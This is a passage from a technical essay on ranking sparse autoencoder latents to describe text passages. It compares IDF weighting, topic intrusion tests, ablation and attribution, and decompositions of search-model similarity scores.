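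Der and colleagues chose these examples by hand because they showed the contrast well. They also report that a language model judged that the turn-averaged latents described a turn more completely. This supports the idea that the choice of SAE can matter as much as the weighting, since no rarity weight can add a latent that isn't on the list. They found by inspection that taking the maximum instead of the sum gave much worse lists, as Clavié and colleagues found for search. But they ranked latents by activation in all these comparisons, so their results are not evidence for or against IDF.

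In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) compared topic models built from SAE latents with older models that describe a topic by a list of words. They gave a language model a document with descriptions from two topic models and had it choose the one that fitted better. Across eight data sets, the language model consistently chose the topics made from latents. The same method would suit a comparison of two weightings of one passage's latents.

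### Topic intrusion

Topic model researchers designed a direct test of a document's concept list long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) paid online workers to complete two intrusion tests on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia.

In word intrusion, the workers saw the five most probable words of a topic and one word from elsewhere. Most people can see that "apple" doesn't belong with "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". The test shows whether a topic is coherent, but it doesn't involve any document. Park's intrusion test is a version that uses passages instead of words and a latent instead of a topic.

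In topic intrusion, the workers saw the title and first few sentences of an article alongside four topics, each shown as eight words. Three were the topics the model ranked highest for the article, and the fourth was a random topic with a low probability for it. The workers had to find the one that didn't belong. This task does test a document's list, but Park's group did not adapt it.

Chang and colleagues scored the answers by topic log odds. If $\theta_t$ is the model's weight for the true intruder and $\theta_s$ its weight for the topic that worker $s$ chose, the score for an article with $S$ workers is

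$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log\theta_t-\log\theta_s\right).$$

The best possible score is 0. A worker who wrongly picks one of the article's main topics lowers the score a lot, while one who picks a topic with a weight close to the intruder's lowers it only slightly. The article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored near the top. The one titled "Book" scored near the bottom, perhaps because it has no single subject and touches on history, science and commerce.

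*An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) repeated the test with five topic models and exposed a flaw in the score. A model that gives every topic nearly the same weight scores close to 0 whatever the workers choose. The score has another problem with SAE latents, because an intruder that isn't active on the passage has a weight of zero and $\log 0$ is undefined. Counting correct answers is simpler and avoids both problems.

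For the 1960s passage, a topic intrusion question could show the labels for benchmarks of 1960, income, fashion and April weather, where April weather is the intruder. If readers choose April weather, they agree with the list. If they choose fashion, the list has ranked a doubtful latent too high. Topic intrusion can therefore detect irrelevant latents that matching a list to its passage would miss. If a llama latent were among the top three, for example, readers would often choose it instead of the intruder.

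The intruder test is much worse at detecting generic latents than irrelevant ones. "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" fits almost any passage, so readers would seldom choose it as the intruder, and an unweighted list full of such labels could score very well. Asking readers to match a list to its passage has the opposite weakness. Generic labels make the right passage harder to find, but an irrelevant label does little harm as long as another label is distinctive. A fair test of IDF needs both tasks, because IDF removes generic latents and sometimes promotes irrelevant ones.

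Chang's results are also a reason not to judge lists by search results alone. The correlated topic model was usually the best at predicting unseen text, but it did worst with human judges.

### An experiment that compares the weightings

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people lists for the same passages under different weightings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) uses ratings and intruder detection, but to evaluate topics rather than lists for individual passages. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) adds a test of whether people can recognise words from two mixed topics, and calls the cost of human annotation one of the main obstacles to such work.

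Older experiments have tested rankings of a topic's words on people. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content* (2012) used word intrusion to compare three ways of choosing a topic's top words, including one based on frequency and exclusivity, the two quantities that FREX combines. *Topic representation* (2018) compared rankings of the same topic's words. In its hardest version of the task, the intruder came from ranks 11 to 100 of the same topic, so people could find it only if the top words were more representative than the ones below them.

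An experiment on passages could combine these ideas:

1. Choose several hundred passages and use one SAE with one fixed set of labels throughout.
2. For each passage, make a list of five labels under each weighting. Hide the scores.
3. Give each passage nine distractors on the same subject. Choose them by ordinary word search, because choosing them by SimLM's vectors or by latents could favour one of the lists.
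4. Have each reader see a passage only once, with one of its lists, and rotate the lists among readers.
5. Record whether the reader finds the passage, and run topic intrusion on the same lists with other readers.

The choice of lists determines what the experiment can show.

| Comparison | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| Activation × IDF against plain activation | IDF helps or harms readers |
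| Activation × IDF against a 10% frequency cut-off | A graded weight adds something to deleting generic latents |
| The IDF list against the same five labels in random order | Readers use the order |
| The IDF list with scores against the same list without | Readers use the numbers |
| The IDF list against five random active latents | Ranking matters at all |

The test wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose readers find the passage 70% of the time with plain activation and 80% of the time with IDF, and that for 30% of passages they succeed with one list but not the other. About 235 passages would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With two readings per passage, that is 470 answers, fewer than the 600 that Park's group collected for its first test. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 780 passages if the two lists led to different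 outcomes on 25% of them.

Similar distractors favour rare latents in this experiment, because a list scores well if it captures whatever distinguishes a passage from its neighbours. As in the search tests, a list for a complaint about a late delivery could score well without mentioning that the delivery was late. The experiment therefore also needs to measure whether the list names the main subject.

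One way to test this is to have people write down each passage's main subjects before they see any list. A researcher can then count how often a label in the top five matches one of those subjects, and reuse the same notes for every new weighting. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do something similar for images. They match latents to attributes that people have already marked, such as a striped belly on a bird, and let several latents together represent one attribute. They also make pairs of images that differ in a single attribute and check whether the matched latents switch on or off with it. For a text, one could change the dates in the 1960s passage to the 1990s and see whether the label for the 1960s drops off the list.

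Klotz and colleagues also ran their measures on untrained SAEs, which have random weights, and found that the existing measures they tried could not reliably distinguish these from trained ones. A list from an untrained SAE, labelled in the usual way, would also be a useful control for the reading experiment. If readers can identify passages from those lists almost as often as from a trained SAE's lists, the distractors are too easy.

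A language model could replace the readers in most of the trials, which would make it practical to test a dozen weightings. But the correlations with human judgment come from tests of latents and labels, and a model may use lists differently than people do. It might use all five labels equally when people mostly look at the first two. Collecting human answers for a few hundred of the same trials would show whether the model ranks the weightings in the same order as people.

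## Is the most salient concept the one the model uses?

Readers can learn from a ranked list what a passage is about without learning which latents would change the model's output if altered.

Ablation directly tests whether the model uses a concept. One sets the concept's latent to zero, reruns the rest of the model and measures the change in the output. Zeroing the latent usually means subtracting $z_i d_i$, its activation times its decoder column, from the model's vector. This leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. But each latent needs its own run, which is slow for a text with thousands of active latents.

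Attribution, the product of activation and gradient introduced earlier, estimates all these effects from a single backward pass through the model. In terms of the vector $x$ that the SAE reads, it is

$$a_i = z_i\,(d_i\cdot\nabla_x m).$$

The part in brackets is the output's sensitivity, or how much $m$ changes per unit of the latent. A latent with an activation of 5 and a sensitivity of 0.1 contributes 0.5, while one with an activation of 1 and a sensitivity of 2 contributes 2. Ranking by activation puts the first latent higher, even though the second contributes four times as much.

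Sensitivity alone isn't enough either. In an experiment on an image model in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), one latent ranked 146th by sensitivity but second by attribution, because its activation was so strong.

No amount of activation data can fully replace the gradient. Suppose two latents always have the same activation, but the output depends only on the second. They have the same IDF and the same correlation with the output, yet ablating the first doesn't change the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more generally that if an edit pushes the model's vector in a direction that the observed texts never vary in, statistics about those texts can't determine the edit's effect, or even its sign.

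### Ranking by activation and ranking by effect

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They asked it for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set $m$ to its score for Sacramento, the right answer, minus its score for Albany. The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

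The researchers admit the example is somewhat cherry-picked. When they asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the latents for California and Los Angeles had little effect. A latent's influence therefore depends on the question, even when the subject stays the same.

In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with Gemma 2 9B. They took questions the model had answered correctly about short passages, set the top-ranked latents to zero on every token, and counted how many answers still matched exactly.

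| Latents set to zero | Ranked by mean activation | Ranked by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

A latent's activation gives some information about its influence, since removing the 30 lowest-ranked latents under either method left about 98% of the answers intact. But it is a poor guide to which latents belong at the top of the list, the part readers see. Neither this test nor the one on Claude weighted latents by rarity. IDF might well have ranked the Lakers latent higher, because few texts mention the team.

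Guo and colleagues give an example in which the most influential latent lowers the probability of the correct answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent that ranked first in a statistical search for relevant latents barely changed this, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They picked the example after seeing the results, but it still shows that a list of influential latents should give the sign of each latent's effect, so that readers can tell whether the latent makes an output more or less likely.

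Across four models, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where it had any effect. A linear model fitted to activations was right in only 17–35%. This is worse than guessing, partly because the linear model used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents active only on earlier tokens, which counted as an error.

Attribution is also limited because it relies on the output changing at a constant rate. When Guo and colleagues pushed the model along a latent's direction by up to the latent's highest observed activation, attribution nearly always gave the right sign. At five times that distance, the estimate was wrong by more than half for most latents.

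Choosing latents by their effect also helps when changing what a model writes. Arad and colleagues dropped latents with output scores below 0.1 before steering Gemma 2 9B, and the average score on a standard benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. These are gains of 86% and 21% over their own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to lower scores that other researchers had reported for SAEs.

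A latent can be highly distinctive and still have a modest effect on the model's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines latents in GPT-2 that each respond to one particular name, on prompts where the model has to choose between two people. The model's preference for the right name averaged 3.71. Ablating one of these latents lowered that preference by 0.67 on average when the latent's name was the answer, and hardly at all otherwise. With fifteen of these latents ablated at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts.

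This result also points to a weakness of ablation. If either of two latents is enough to produce an answer, ablating just one doesn't change the answer, so both seem unimportant. Ablating related latents together gives a fairer estimate of their importance.

### Influential concepts in text classification

Text classifiers are well suited to studying influence because they output a single label. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) covers seven classifiers, from BERT to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, detecting offensive tweets and judging the sentiment of tweets.

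They trained an SAE on one vector per text, with two additions. A small classifier had to reproduce the language model's decisions from a subset of the latents, which encouraged the SAE to put whatever mattered for the decision into that subset. A penalty discouraged latents from being active on more than 10% of texts.

They compared this SAE with a plain one and with three other ways of extracting concepts, taking 20 concepts from each. To measure influence, they ablated each concept and counted how often the predicted label changed on the texts where the concept was active. Averaging over all texts would hide rare concepts. For example, one that is active on 2% of texts and changes 30% of their labels would score only 0.6%. To measure coherence, they used a separate model to check how similar the texts that activate a concept are to one another. These are averages over the seven classifiers,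 calculated from the published scores:

| Method | Labels changed | Similarity of texts (standardised) | Texts on which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| SAE with both additions | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |
| Plain SAE | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| Independent component analysis | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |

The additions roughly doubled the SAE's average influence, but nearly all of the gain came from the five smaller models. On the two largest, the plain SAE did about as well, with an influence of 11.6% against 11.3% with the additions on one model and 16.0% against 17.6% on the other. When Le Bail and colleagues tested the additions separately, the small classifier raised influence and the penalty on frequent latents raised coherence. Making latents rarer thus seems largely separate from making them affect the decision.

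HI-Concept came first on influence, as expected, since it trains its concepts to affect the output. Its concepts are active on about half of the texts, so IDF would give them a typical weight of about 0.7, compared with 2.4 for the modified SAE's concepts. In some tasks, influential concepts may have to be common. If half of all film reviews are negative, a latent for negative opinions will be active on about half of the reviews, and IDF would lower its rank even though it could determine the label.

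### What a search model's score consists of

A search model's output is the similarity between two texts, and *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, argues that explaining it requires special methods because it depends on how the two interact. With an embedding SAE, one can write the interaction out. Each reconstructed vector is an offset $b$ plus the sum of the active latents' directions, so the dot product of a query $q$ and a passage $d$ is

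$$\hat x_q\cdot\hat x_d = \|b\|^2 + \sum_i z_{q,i}\,(b\cdot d_i) + \sum_j z_{d,j}\,(b\cdot d_j) + \sum_{i,j} z_{q,i}\,z_{d,j}\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The first two terms are the same for every passage. The third favours certain passages whatever the query is. The last has one entry for every pair of a query latent and a passage latent. If both are the same latent, $d_i\cdot d_i = 1$ and the entry is the product of the two activations. Pairs of different latents also contribute, unless their directions are at right angles.

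Suppose a query activates "cheap flights" at 2 and "travel" at 1.5, and a passage activates "budget airlines" at 3 and "travel" at 1. Let the directions for cheap flights and budget airlines have a dot product of 0.6, and let the other pairs of different latents be at right angles. Leaving out the offset, the score is

$$2\times 3\times 0.6 + 1.5\times 1 = 5.1.$$

A list of shared latents would show only "travel", which accounts for 1.5. The other 3.6 comes from two latents that each appear in only one text.

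Such pairs are unavoidable because, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, directions can't all be at right angles when there are more latents than dimensions. Park's SAE has 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions. Even if the directions were spread as evenly as possible, a typical dot product between two of them would be about 0.036. But 32 active latents on each side make about 1,000 pairs, which together would add or subtract roughly as much as one shared latent if the signs were random and the activations equal. Directions for related concepts probably overlap more, so the real contribution could be larger.

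In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested lists of shared latents by editing the passage vectors of another search model, e5-large. Removing the directions of latents that a passage shared with the query lowered the similarity between passage and query on all seven data sets. Removing the directions of latents found only in the passage tended to raise it.

Shared latents therefore account for part of the score, but the second result doesn't prove that pairs of different latents matter. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the vectors, so an unshared latent can lower the score just by lengthening the passage's vector. If the query points along a shared direction, and the passage has 3 units of that direction and 4 units of an unrelated one, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6, compared with 1 without the unrelated part.

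A list of shared latents may reveal little, as one of Cai's examples shows. A query about Marx's account of profit and a passage about surplus value shared only two latents in an ordinary SAE, "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Cai and colleagues also used a small network to predict vectors for a summary of the passage, a statement of its uses, and a set of questions and answers about it, and looked for latents in those vectors. This added "Surplus value and capitalist profit" to the shared latents, which was active on the query but not on the passage's own vector.

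Removing the latents found this way from the original passage vectors lowered similarity more than removing the same number of latents chosen from the ordinary list. But their SAE had also trained on different texts, so the extra vectors may not explain the whole difference.

A simpler remedy is to compute attribution. For a dot product, the gradient with respect to the passage's vector is the query's vector, so the contribution of passage latent $j$ is

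$$a_j = z_{d,j}\,(d_j\cdot x_q).$$

This is exact, and it includes every pair that involves the latent. In the example, "budget airlines" gets 3.6 and "travel" gets 1.5, so the more important concept comes first even though it isn't active on the query. Cosine similarity divides all the contributions for one query and passage by the same number, which doesn't change their order.

The contributions still omit whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For Park and colleagues' most readable SAE, the omitted part is 19% of the variation in SimLM's vectors, but the rankings from the reconstructed vectors had a correlation of about 0.93 with SimLM's own.

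### Faithful or distinctive

IDF doesn't appear in the expansion. Suppose a query activates the latents for "definitions" and for benchmarks of 1960 equally. If we count only exact matches, the "definitions" latent adds more than five times as much as the other to the 1960s passage's unnormalised score, yet the weighted list puts it at zero. The list therefore doesn't show the larger contribution to the score that SimLM computed.

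Explaining a passage's rank is slightly different from explaining its score, because a latent that adds the same amount to every passage doesn't affect their order. Subtracting each latent's average contribution to the competing passages from its contribution to this one accounts for that. Like IDF, this moves generic latents down the list when they don't affect the order, but a common latent can still rank high if its strength differs enough between passages.

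The best way to rank latents depends on what the reader wants to know. To find out why a classifier flagged a message or why a search returned the wrong passage, a reader needs latents ranked by influence, ideally with ablations to check the first few. Someone who wants to know what an unfamiliar passage is about needs distinctive latents, whether or not SimLM would use them to answer a query. Multiplying attribution by IDF doesn't serve both purposes, because the result explains the score of a search system that weights latents by rarity, which SimLM doesn't do.
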